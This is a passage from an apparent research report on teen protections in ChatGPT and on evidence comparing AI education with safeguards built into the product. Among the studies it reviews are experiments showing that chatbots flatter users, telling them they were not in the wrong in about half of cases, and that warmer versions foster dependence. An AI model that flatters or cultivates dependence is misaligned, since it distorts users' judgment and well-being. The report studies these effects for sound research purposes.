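| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

Each row covers only some of the 201 prompts, so the smaller changes are uncertain. The drop for depression is too large to dismiss for that reason, and that row is the closest to Maya's message about feeling low for weeks. After the launch, ChatGPT would probably have told her to talk to an adult, but it almost certainly would not have named a hotline.

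Whether Maya needs a hotline that night depends on how bad things are, and finding that out requires asking her. Before the launch, 28% of answers ended with a question, typically about whether the user was safe or had symptoms, compared with 2% afterwards. This may be the most serious change in the test, because a teenager who writes something vague gets a reply based only on that message, while a counselor would try to find out more first.

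For suicide and self-harm, 88% of answers offered some crisis resource in both rounds, well above the average but below the 95% that Common Sense Media requires for clear disclosures. The group sets this threshold itself, with clinical advice, and accepts that humans also miss cases. Answers about eating disorders never named a hotline, but the share offering some crisis resource rose from 78% to 83%.

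The clinical reviewers judged much of the advice after the launch to be sound, and some of it better than before. Answers were also about half as long, which should help a frightened reader. But the wording became harder, rising on matched prompts from an eighth-grade level to almost a tenth-grade level on a standard readability formula. The formula counts syllables and sentence lengths, so a few medical terms can raise the result, but a 13-year-old might well not understand them. An hour into one conversation about disordered eating, the tester received a request to rate the app.

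OpenAI disputes this, telling Fried that its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both findings could be true. If more teenagers used ChatGPT when school started, or more accounts moved into teen mode, the number of hotline displays could rise while the share of answers with a hotline fell. Common Sense Media says OpenAI has published no safety data for individual features that would let outsiders check.

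### Telling a parent

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent can receive alerts after linking accounts with a teenager. Either one can send the invitation, and the other must accept it. Specially trained human reviewers look at serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before ChatGPT notifies the parent. The company can also notify a parent when it closes a teenager's account over conversations about violence. An alert describes the type of concern but includes none of the conversation. Either one can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent gets a message if the teenager does.

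OpenAI deliberately keeps these alerts narrow. In a July 2026 update, it said the violence alerts were not meant for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. Frequent false alarms would annoy parents and might teach teenagers to hide their conversations. Maya's message about feeling low might not count as a serious self-harm concern, and then her mother would get no alert even if every part of the system worked.

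Common Sense Media tested the alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account before the conversation began. Testers played four invented teenagers in crisis, each of whom explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, although OpenAI's target is to send one within an hour.

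OpenAI objected that new links take time to start working. Its help page now says that alerts may not begin for up to a few hours after linking, a detail added around the time of the assessment. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, answered in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts. The assessment confirms that only some of the links were more than three hours old, but it doesn't say how many. If only three or four were old enough, the test shows much less than "more than a dozen accounts" suggests.

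The group's wider mental health tests provide better evidence, because those accounts stayed linked for weeks. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account, 541 of which called for a crisis resource. They received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which called for a resource, and received one alert about self-harm and one about disordered eating. Both came within an hour of testing on those subjects. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation, so a parent would find it hard to know what had prompted it.

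The 792 worrying prompts triggered only four alerts, but nobody would want an alert for every one. A fairer test is whether a parent learned of each kind of danger quickly, and by that standard the account tested after the launch did rather well.

Common Sense Media's evidence doesn't establish its conclusion that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single message is. The accounts that produced alerts had longer histories than the new ones, but they had also been linked for longer and were paid rather than free. Any of these differences could explain the result. The self-harm alert also came from a conversation on August 28, only three days after the second round of testing began, so that account may not have had weeks of history. The tests do show that a teenager can disclose a crisis on a newly linked account without her parent finding out that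 evening.

AI mental health apps made for teenagers respond faster. In Common Sense Media's tests, similar disclosures to these apps led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. The apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and families that install them expect such calls.

Faster alerts aren't always safer. One of the four invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, who might have received the alert. A system that notifies whichever parent has linked an account doesn't distinguish supportive parents from dangerous ones, which is a reason to use human reviewers and to offer teenagers a helpline.

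All of this applies only to linked accounts. Teenagers with unlinked accounts still get ChatGPT's other teen protections, but nobody gets an alert about those teenagers. Torney and Radesky wrote in August 2026 that it was not known how many parents and teenagers had linked their accounts, and that experience with social media suggests most families don't understand or adopt parental controls. When OpenAI introduced the controls in 2025, it published a comment from Torney calling them a good starting point that works best alongside conversations and family rules.

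### Limiting time and homework help

A parent with a linked account can schedule Quiet Hours, during which the teenager can't open ChatGPT. Common Sense Media confirmed that the block works, though it found a way around it. The feature is off by default, so it protects only teenagers whose parents set it up. If Maya's mother had set it to start at ten, Maya would not have asked ChatGPT at eleven whether she was going to fail. She would also have lost help with her chemistry, and any chance that the chatbot would encourage her to talk to someone.

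Break reminders are a gentler measure, and testers saw only two across nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one conversation, not on how long the teenager has been using the app.

The homework features were easy to decline. When testers asked ChatGPT to complete an assignment with Study mode off, it did the work in all 80 attempts, though a reminder to use Study mode appeared in 91% of them. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of the same assignments. With Study mode on, it displayed an option to see the answer in 43% of responses to the 13-year-old with parent-set Study Hours and in 90% of responses to the unlinked 17-year-old.

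OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately lets teenagers leave Study mode, and that it chose a flexible design after consulting education experts and teenagers. This is defensible for a motivated pupil who has already tried a problem twice, and teachers also let pupils check answers. But a parent who sets Study Hours may reasonably believe that she has stopped the chatbot from giving answers.

### Withdrawing a feature

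A company can also remove the risky feature for minors. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. This avoids the hard problem of telling harmless conversations from harmful ones.

Limits for under-18s still depend on recognizing minors. In January 2026, OpenAI's own advisers on wellbeing voted unanimously against a planned "Adult Mode" that would allow erotic chats, partly because they expected minors to find a way in, according to The Decoder. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely in March, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical challenges.

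The more a feature helps teenagers, the more they lose if a company withdraws it. Fourteen-year-olds lose little if they can't use a chatbot for romantic roleplay. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to go much further and close ChatGPT to teenagers until independent tests show that its protections work. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) makes the same demand on behalf of the institute. But most of the failures it describes would not harm a pupil who asks about moles, and she might move to another chatbot if ChatGPT were closed to her.

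### What tests of other chatbots found

The other chatbots may be no safer. In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI with a Stanford Medicine laboratory that studies technology and mental health. It reported that all four had become better at handling explicit statements about suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions common among young people. It rated the use of chatbots for mental health support an unacceptable risk, for everyday anxiety and depression as well as acute crises (Common Sense Media, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 2025).

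The 2026 results for ChatGPT fit this pattern. It named a hotline in 77% of its answers about suicide and self-harm but only 3% of those about depression. Companies have probably worked hardest on the messages that are easiest to identify and most dangerous to miss. It makes sense to start there, but many troubled teenagers write messages like Maya's.

The group's ratings can't show whether chatbots are becoming safer. Its overall rating of ChatGPT worsened from "moderate" to "high" in October 2025 and to "unacceptable" a year later, while OpenAI was adding protections. Over the same period, the group added harder tests, including longer conversations about crises, and it says its last two assessments don't directly measure change.

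Campaigning groups carried out all of these tests. Their findings would be more persuasive if OpenAI published its rates of missed alerts and researchers with no position on teenage access repeated the tests. Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI to give independent evaluators data and access.

### Teenagers outside the limits

Even a perfect teen mode protects only the people who use that product on an account the company recognizes as a minor's. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 67% of those aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, but only 40% named ChatGPT. So at least two in five of the young chatbot users did not name ChatGPT. Some of them may have used it and forgotten to mention it, but many who did name it probably use other chatbots as well.

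Some teenagers use ChatGPT without signing in, or with a false age. Torney and Radesky wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew how well the company detects these users. The closest available figure is the 12% error rate, which doesn't cover anyone who isn't signed in.

Protections can also differ within one company's products. OpenAI's alerts about disordered eating apply to ordinary chats but not to ChatGPT Work or Codex, its tools for longer tasks and programming. An earlier assessment by Common Sense Media found that OpenAI's video app, Sora, let users make lighthearted videos about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts without crisis resources or warnings.

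A stricter company can't solve this on its own, and it may lose young users to a less strict one. School blocks already have this effect, since most teenagers who ran into one while using AI for schoolwork switched to a personal device. If OpenAI closed ChatGPT to minors, some would stop using chatbots, some would claim to be adults and lose the teen protections they have now, and others would switch to another product. No published figures show how many would do each, so nobody can yet say whether closing it would make teenagers safer overall.

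## When the product was changed instead of the user

The tests of ChatGPT for Teens recorded what the chatbot wrote, so they couldn't show whether any teenager was better off. To find that out, researchers have to give similar people different versions of a chatbot and measure how each group fares. A few have done this, mostly for schoolwork or with adults. Other fields, such as road safety, have been comparing education with design changes for decades.

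### A math tutor that gave only hints

The most informative experiment with teenagers took place at a large Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes four 90-minute sessions with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11. (The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.) In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without help. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted toward their grades.

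Only the practice differed between classes. Some pupils had just their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct answer and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

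| Average score out of 100 | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot (GPT Base) | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-only chatbot (GPT Tutor) | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did much better during practice than pupils who had no chatbot, but scored 17% lower on the exam. The estimated loss was 5.4 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations, and the true loss could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. The hint-only chatbot more than doubled practice scores, and pupils who used it did about as well on the exam as those who used a textbook.

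The loss more likely came from pupils copying answers and missing the practice than from the chatbot's mistakes. Pupils most often just asked GPT Base for the answer. When the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, but its errors of logic on a practice problem didn't clearly lower pupils' scores on the matching exam question.

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint-only version, GPT Tutor, wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. This is a problem for any lesson on over-reliance, which depends on pupils noticing when a chatbot is doing their thinking for them. GPT Tutor prevented the loss in learning without pupils having to notice this.

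The experiment can't show how much of the protection came from withholding answers, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' solutions. Staff also stopped pupils from opening other websites, but at home a pupil who wants the answer can bypass the hints, as the testers did by turning off ChatGPT's Study mode.

### What later trials of hints found

In March, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* and found only 20 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect. They concluded that tools with teaching guardrails, such as GPT Tutor, showed more promise than general chatbots. By November the Stanford group had 52 such studies, from a collection of 1,686 papers, and was less sure. In their update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues concluded that tools built for education do not always do better than ordinary chatbots.

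| Who took part | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 199 US college students | Answers with explanations straight away, or encouragement and hints first | Immediate answers led to higher test scores |
| 241 German pupils in grades 7–9 | Ordinary ChatGPT, or a chatbot that also prompted them to use learning strategies or think about the subject's value | No significant difference in knowledge |
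| 6,997 US pupils in grades 6–8 | A math practice program with or without an AI tutor | Slower practice, with no overall gain on a later test |
| 1,423 pupils in grades 7–8 in Sierra Leone | Google's Guided Learning in half of math lessons, or standard teaching | Math scores 0.26 SD higher |

The first result seems to contradict the Turkish one, but the conditions were different. The Turkish pupils could copy a bare answer from a chatbot that was often wrong, while the college students got a correct answer with an explanation. Walker and colleagues also note that the Turkish hints drew on teachers' guidance, whereas AI generated the hints in the American study. Limiting answers probably helps pupils who would otherwise skip the work and hinders those who would have read the explanation.

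At home, many students seem to skip the work. One study in the update analyzed 3.2 million interactions with an American math program before and after ChatGPT's release. Older students began spending less time on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. On supervised tests, their odds of answering the word problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The comparison can't show which students used a chatbot.

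The user's knowledge also matters. Among 179 American undergraduates, those who were better at prompting and checking AI gained the most from studying with ChatGPT. The study did not assign those skills at random, so teaching them might not produce the same benefit. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week article on the review, Schwartz (2026) noted that almost all of the uses the review covered came with caveats.

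### Changing a chatbot's warmth, flattery or voice

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough experiment on emotional risks, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They identified a pattern inside a language model that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They strengthened or weakened this pattern to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 adults had a single conversation.

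At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, users of the warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and afterwards they were about 6 points more inclined to seek out AI companionship. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the cold versions.

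Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependence. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. When the warm version also discussed personal matters and the cold one discussed politics, it was one more person for every 11. These early signals in a general population are not diagnoses.

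Users did not rate the warm versions as more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points). A company could therefore make its chatbot less warm without making it much less useful, though it might lose some customers. Users became most attached to the moderately warm versions and liked the warmest version less. By the researchers' measure, the typical chatbot released in 2025 was already close to that moderate level of warmth.

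In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases. In one of two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. On a 7-point scale, those who got flattery rated themselves about a point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends.

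They also rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better and were more willing to use it again. If Maya complained about a friend to a chatbot like this, she would have little reason to suspect a problem. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for people's attitudes to AI, personality and demographics, so it wasn't confined to naive users. The experiment measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, not what they went on to do.

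A chatbot's voice seems to matter less. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people (average age 40) to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some to a more expressive one. With time spent held equal, the expressive voice left people slightly less lonely (about 0.04 SD) and less emotionally dependent (about 0.15 SD) than typing did. These advantages disappeared among heavy users.

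Across all versions, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

Such experiments rarely include teenagers. Kim and colleagues' comparison of a warm and a neutral chatbot included children aged 11 to 15, but the children only read two scripted conversations. No month-long trial with under-18s appears to have been published. The results in adults show that a chatbot's design can change users' attachment and judgment without any lesson about AI, but the size of the effect on teenagers is unknown.

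### Teenage drivers

Driver education is the closest older parallel, because it also teaches teenagers to use something both useful and dangerous. *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001), a Cochrane systematic review, covered three randomized trials with nearly 18,000 pupils and found no evidence that the courses reduced crashes. In one trial, 87% of pupils offered driver education got a license, compared with 84% of the others. The courses led teenagers to get licenses sooner, and Roberts and Kwan warned that this might slightly increase the number in crashes.

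Graduated licensing limits the driving instead. New drivers first drive with an adult beside them, then alone but not late at night or with several friends in the car, and get a full license later. Another Cochrane review, *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011), covered 34 studies. Crashes among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15% and injury crashes by about 21%. The studies compared places or periods with and without the rules, so they are weaker evidence than randomized trials, but the results all showed reductions.

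Part of the gain came from keeping 16-year-olds off the road, and some of the danger may only have moved to later ages. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) linked the strictest programs to 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds. The increase may be because some teenagers waited until 18, when most of the rules no longer applied, and started with less practice.

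Driver education had better results in Nebraska, where graduated licensing also limits new drivers. Shell, Newman and colleagues (2015) compared teenagers who took driver education with teenagers who logged supervised driving hours instead (*Driver education and teen crashes and traffic violations in the first two years of driving in a graduated licensing system*). In their first year, 11.1% of the driver education group crashed, compared with 12.9% of the supervised driving group. Families chose between the two, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of families that choose a course.

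The early licenses are the most relevant part of this history for chatbots. A course that makes parents and pupils feel prepared can lead to more exposure, which can cancel out the benefit of what the pupils learned. If a school's AI course persuaded Maya's mother that parental controls were no longer needed, Maya could end up less safe even if she had learned something from it.

### Medicine bottles

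In the 1970s the United States began to require caps on prescription medicines that small children find hard to open. *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (Rodgers, 1996) estimated that the caps cut deaths among children under 5 by up to 45% and prevented about 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. But *A Controlled Field Trial of a Poisoning Prevention Method* (Fergusson, Horwood and colleagues, 1982), a study of 1,156 preschool children in New Zealand, found no reduction in poisonings from warning stickers aimed at children and meant for containers at home.

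Safety features can also make people careless. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that safety caps led some parents to leave medicines within reach, or to leave awkward caps off, and that poisonings from some products rose as a result. Rodgers' estimate suggests that the caps still did more good than harm, at least for deaths from prescription drugs. But a teen mode could have a similar effect if parents assume it will alert them to problems and stop asking their children about their chatbot use.

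Education had one major success with medicines. Around 1980, researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox, and health authorities warned parents and doctors. *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999) shows that reported cases fell from a peak of 555 in a year to no more than 36 a year from 1987 on. Adults only had to remember not to give these children aspirin, and another painkiller was on the same shelf. A rule like "never type your address" is similarly simple, but "notice when the chatbot is only telling you what you want to hear" is much harder to follow.

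### Phishing at work

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. They are a closer comparison to a manipulative chatbot than cars are, because the danger comes as a plausible message. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten simulated phishing campaigns sent over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large California hospital system. The failure rate among employees who received training after clicking was only 1.7% lower than among those who received none. Most spent less than a minute on the training page. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fall for later emails, but people who finish a course may be more careful to begin with.

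*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees at another company. The usual training did not make people more resistant to phishing and may have made some more likely to click. The paper suggests that the training may have given employees a false sense of security. Warnings on suspicious emails helped, and so did a button for reporting them, because a few alert employees could then protect everyone else.

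Technical controls can make a user's mistake harmless. In 2017, Google began requiring its employees to log in with a physical security key, without which a stolen password is useless. The following year, it told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the change.

Training can still work when it is well designed. In *School of Phish* (2009), Kumaraguru, Cranshaw and colleagues trained people at an American university with short messages that appeared when they fell for a simulated attack. The 515 participants included students and staff. Those who were trained were still better at avoiding phishing 28 days later and no less willing to click on genuine links, so they had become more discerning rather than more suspicious of links in general. It is unclear why training worked there and not at the hospital, but people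 at work have many other things to do, and a teenager at home has nobody making her finish a training page.

### Drug education in schools

D.A.R.E., in which police officers teach pupils to refuse drugs, was for years the most widespread drug program in American schools. *How Effective Is Drug Abuse Resistance Education?* (Ennett, Tobler and colleagues, 1994) pooled eight evaluations and found that the program improved pupils' knowledge about drugs by 0.42 standard deviations but reduced their drug use by only 0.06. *Assessing the Effects of School-Based Drug Education* (Rosenbaum and Hanson, 1998), a six-year study, found no lasting benefit overall and slightly more drug use among suburban pupils who had taken the program.

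Life Skills Training, a longer program, did much better. Pupils had 30 sessions over three years (15 classes in grade 7, then ten booster sessions in grade 8 and five in grade 9) and practiced handling social pressure and anxiety as well as refusing drugs. *Long-term Follow-up Results of a Randomized Drug Abuse Prevention Trial in a White Middle-class Population* (Botvin, Baker and colleagues, 1995) reports on 3,597 pupils from 56 schools, followed to grade 12. The program cut smoking, drinking and marijuana use by 44% at best, but 40% of the original pupils had dropped out of the study by then, and Botvin created the program. Even so, it is the strongest evidence here that teaching can change what teenagers do under pressure.

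Limits on access also work. *Reviews of Evidence Regarding Interventions to Reduce Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (Shults, Elder and colleagues, 2001) found that crashes in the affected age groups typically fell by 16% when American states raised the drinking age and rose by 10% when they lowered it. But restricting one product can push people toward a worse one. After the manufacturer of the painkiller OxyContin made the pills harder to crush in 2010, misuse of OxyContin fell, but *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) found that heroin deaths rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest. Restricting a chatbot could similarly push teenagers toward a less careful one, though that would be a far less dangerous substitute than heroin.

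### How well the comparison fits chatbots

A child-resistant medicine cap is meant to prevent poisoning, and everyone agrees that a poisoned toddler is a failure. A chatbot may explain moles and answer a message about feeling low in the same conversation, and experts can disagree about whether the second answer was good. Researchers could tell within a few years whether caps and licensing rules worked because hospitals and police record poisonings and crashes, but nobody keeps a comparable count of teenagers harmed by chatbots.

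Limits also have greater drawbacks when they apply to speech. A safety cap delays an adult by a few seconds. A chatbot that refuses to discuss self-harm might turn away a girl who wants to know how to help a friend, and one that avoids sex might leave a boy without an answer to a question he is too embarrassed to ask anyone else. The history of packaging and driving is therefore weak evidence for banning whole subjects from chatbot conversations.

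The evidence is stronger for limits that change how a chatbot behaves without closing off a topic. In Turkey, pupils who got hints instead of answers did as well on the exam as those with textbooks, and British adults found a chatbot with a cooler tone as helpful as a warm one. Companies can also test such changes by randomly assigning users to one of two versions, which is easier than it is for governments to test a licensing rule. Long experiments on teenagers' feelings would need independent oversight, however.

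Enforcement is weaker for chatbots because police can check a driver's license, while a chatbot company usually relies on the age a user gives or on an estimate. A teen mode also usually ends at 18, just as the strictest driving rules do. But graduated licensing requires supervised practice before it lifts the limits. A teen mode could similarly relax between 13 and 17 as the user learns to check answers and to close the chat when it isn't helping. ChatGPT's teen mode does not yet seem to do this.

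## Which risks each side can cover: a worked calculation

No published trial appears to have compared giving teenagers a course with giving them a safer chatbot. Simple arithmetic can still show how good a lesson would have to be to match a safeguard of a given quality, and which unknowns matter most.

### The model

Picture 1,000 conversations in which a chatbot would harm a teenager if nobody had taught her anything and the product had no limits. A lesson prevents a share L of that harm:

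L = c × e × r × t

The share of pupils the lesson reaches is c, and e is the share of the harm it prevents among them straight afterwards. Retention, r, is how much of that effect is left when the conversation happens, and transfer, t, is how much carries over from classroom exercises to a real chat. A lesson must also work when Maya is tired and frightened, and t includes this condition.

A safeguard prevents a share S:

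S = a × d

The safeguard applies in a fraction a of the risky conversations and handles a fraction d of those well. If the lesson alone prevents a fraction L of the harm, the safeguard alone prevents a fraction S, and the two work independently, the fraction of harm that remains is (1 − L) × (1 − S).

The values in this example are assumptions. Suppose a lesson reaches 80% of pupils, prevents 30% of the harm at first, keeps 80% of that effect and carries half of it over to chatbots. Suppose the safeguard applies in 60% of risky conversations and handles 70% of those well.

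L = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.096, or about 10%

S = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, or 42%

Harm remaining: 0.904 × 0.58 ≈ 0.52, or 52%

Of the 1,000 conversations, 904 still go wrong with only the lesson, 580 with only the safeguard and 524 with both. None of the lesson's four numbers is terrible, but together they mean that the lesson alone prevents only about a tenth of the harm.

To match this safeguard alone, the lesson would need a first effect of:

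0.42 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 1.31

That means preventing 131% of the harm among the pupils it reached, which is impossible. Even a perfect lesson would prevent only 32% of the harm overall, because some pupils miss it and the rest forget part of it or fail to apply it. If the safeguard handled only 20% of conversations well (d = 0.2), S would fall to 0.12 and a lesson could match it with a first effect of 0.375, which is ambitious but conceivable. Whether a lesson can replace a safeguard therefore depends on the safeguard as much as on the lesson. With the other values unchanged, the safeguard would prevent more harm than even a perfect lesson if d were above about 0.53.

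### Which numbers have evidence behind them

| Input | Assumed | Nearest evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, pupils reached | 0.8 | 26% of teenagers recalled a class discussion of AI accuracy | Measured, but surveys disagree |
| e, first effect | 0.3 | 13% and 56% fewer errors of particular kinds in two small school studies | Weak |
| r, retention | 0.8 | 77% after a year in East Africa | Good for long courses on health claims |
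| t, transfer | 0.5 | None | A guess |
| a, safeguard applies | 0.6 | ChatGPT's software at times missed 12% of minors | Partly measured |
| d, handled well | 0.7 | 74% of warranted crisis referrals | Measured for one risk in one product |

The 0.8 for reach is generous. Education Week (2026) reports that nearly eight in ten educators said high school students in their district were getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. But educators could say this even if only some classes covered the subject, so the share of pupils who had a lesson may be lower. If the pupils' own figure of 26% is nearer the truth, L drops to 3%. Parents fill some of the gap. In a British survey, Nominet's *Understanding risks and staying safe*, 37% of young people said they learned to use AI safely from parents or carers, but only 24% of those aged 15 to 17 did. Older teenagers also take personal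 problems to AI most often.

The first effect, e, depends on which mistakes researchers count. The table uses two figures: pupils left about 56% fewer weak prompts uncorrected after the French workshop, and the Estonian text cut acceptance of wrong answers by 13%. Counting the right answers that Estonian pupils rejected would make e negative.

Flattery may be harder to teach about. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 adults rank items for survival scenarios, first alone and then with a chatbot. Everyone watched a video about AI that covered its tendency to agree with users. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, and the other learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. After the second training, the chatbot less often copied a user's mistake into the same place in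 its own ranking. It still picked up wrong items from users about as often, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. The study was small and had no untrained group, so it can't rule out a modest benefit, but e was close to zero for the accuracy of people's final rankings, which is the outcome that matters.

A retention of 0.8 fits courses of about six hours. For a single lesson, retention may be near zero after three months, which would make L near zero whatever the other numbers are.

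The value of 0.5 for transfer, t, is a guess. Komissarov describes a trial that would replace it with a measurement. Researchers would compare inoculation-style AI lessons with purely factual ones and with no lesson, then record how people used AI after a delay. They would also check whether learning to resist one kind of distortion helped with others. The right value for t also depends on how e was measured. The French pupils used a chatbot in their test, so t has to cover only the step from school to home, and 0.5 may be too low. For a course on news or health claims, t must also cover the change from judging a claim to holding a conversation, so 0.5 looks too high.

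The value of a can be checked roughly. In the Common Sense Media survey, about 60% of young chatbot users named ChatGPT. If only ChatGPT had protections, and its software recognized 88% of minors, a would be about 0.53 (0.60 × 0.88). Other companies' protections raise the true value, while false ages and signed-out use lower it. This estimate is a share of users, not of risky conversations. For parental alerts, a is surely much lower, because they require a linked account.

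The value of d changes over a conversation. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), answers to clear mental health prompts were often appropriate in brief exchanges, but protections weakened as conversations went on. If d were 0.7 in short conversations and 0.2 in long ones, and each kind carried half the risk, the average would be 0.45. A referral is also only a proxy for safety, since a teenager can read a hotline number and not call it.

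Changing the doubtful inputs one at a time shows which of them matter.

| What changes | Lesson prevents | Safeguard prevents | Harm left with both | First effect the lesson needs to match the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 42% | 52% | 1.31 |
| Transfer is 0.1 | 2% | 42% | 57% | 6.56 |
| Transfer is complete (1.0) | 19% | 42% | 47% | 0.66 |
| Lesson reaches 26% of pupils | 3% | 42% | 56% | 4.04 |
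| Safeguard handles 45% well | 10% | 27% | 66% | 0.84 |
| Safeguard handles 20% well | 10% | 12% | 80% | 0.38 |

Values above 1 in the last column are impossible. Raising transfer from almost none to complete changes the remaining harm by ten points, while varying d across its plausible range changes it by more than 25. Even with complete transfer and the French workshop's 0.56 as the first effect, a lesson would prevent about 36% of the harm, less than the safeguard's 42%. Researchers need a measurement of t to judge lessons, but parents would learn more about their child's safety from a reliable figure for d.

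### When lessons and safeguards affect each other

The formula for the remaining harm assumes that a pupil who misses the lesson is as likely as anyone else to have a working safeguard, which is probably false. In fall 2024, 67% of low-poverty American school districts trained teachers on AI, against 39% of high-poverty ones, according to a RAND survey described by K-12 Dive. Child Trends' *Fewer AI Trainings in Schools Serving Students of Color* reports a similar gap by race in federal data. Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2023) reviewed 40 studies in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* and found that families' use of parental controls depends partly on their digital skills and how involved the parents are. None of these sources followed the same children through both school and home, so the overlap between missing the lesson and lacking a safeguard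 is likely but unmeasured.

Suppose a district has two halves with equal numbers of risky conversations. In the first, the course reaches every pupil and the safeguard applies 90% of the time. In the second, the course reaches 60% of pupils and the safeguard applies 30% of the time. The averages are still 80% and 60%, and 53% of the harm remains across the district, one percentage point more than before. But the first half is left with 33% of its harm and the second with 73%.

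Children with the least protection may also have risky conversations most often. Internet Matters' *Me, myself & AI* (2025) reports that British children with special educational needs, or a health condition that needs professional help, were more likely to use chatbots as companions, and that some did so because they had nobody else to speak to. If the second half of the district had twice as many risky conversations as the first, 60% of all the harm would remain.

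Safeguards could also make parents less watchful. Viscusi's "lulling effect" with medicine caps is the best-known example. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with safety caps, though Rodgers' later estimate was more favorable to the caps.

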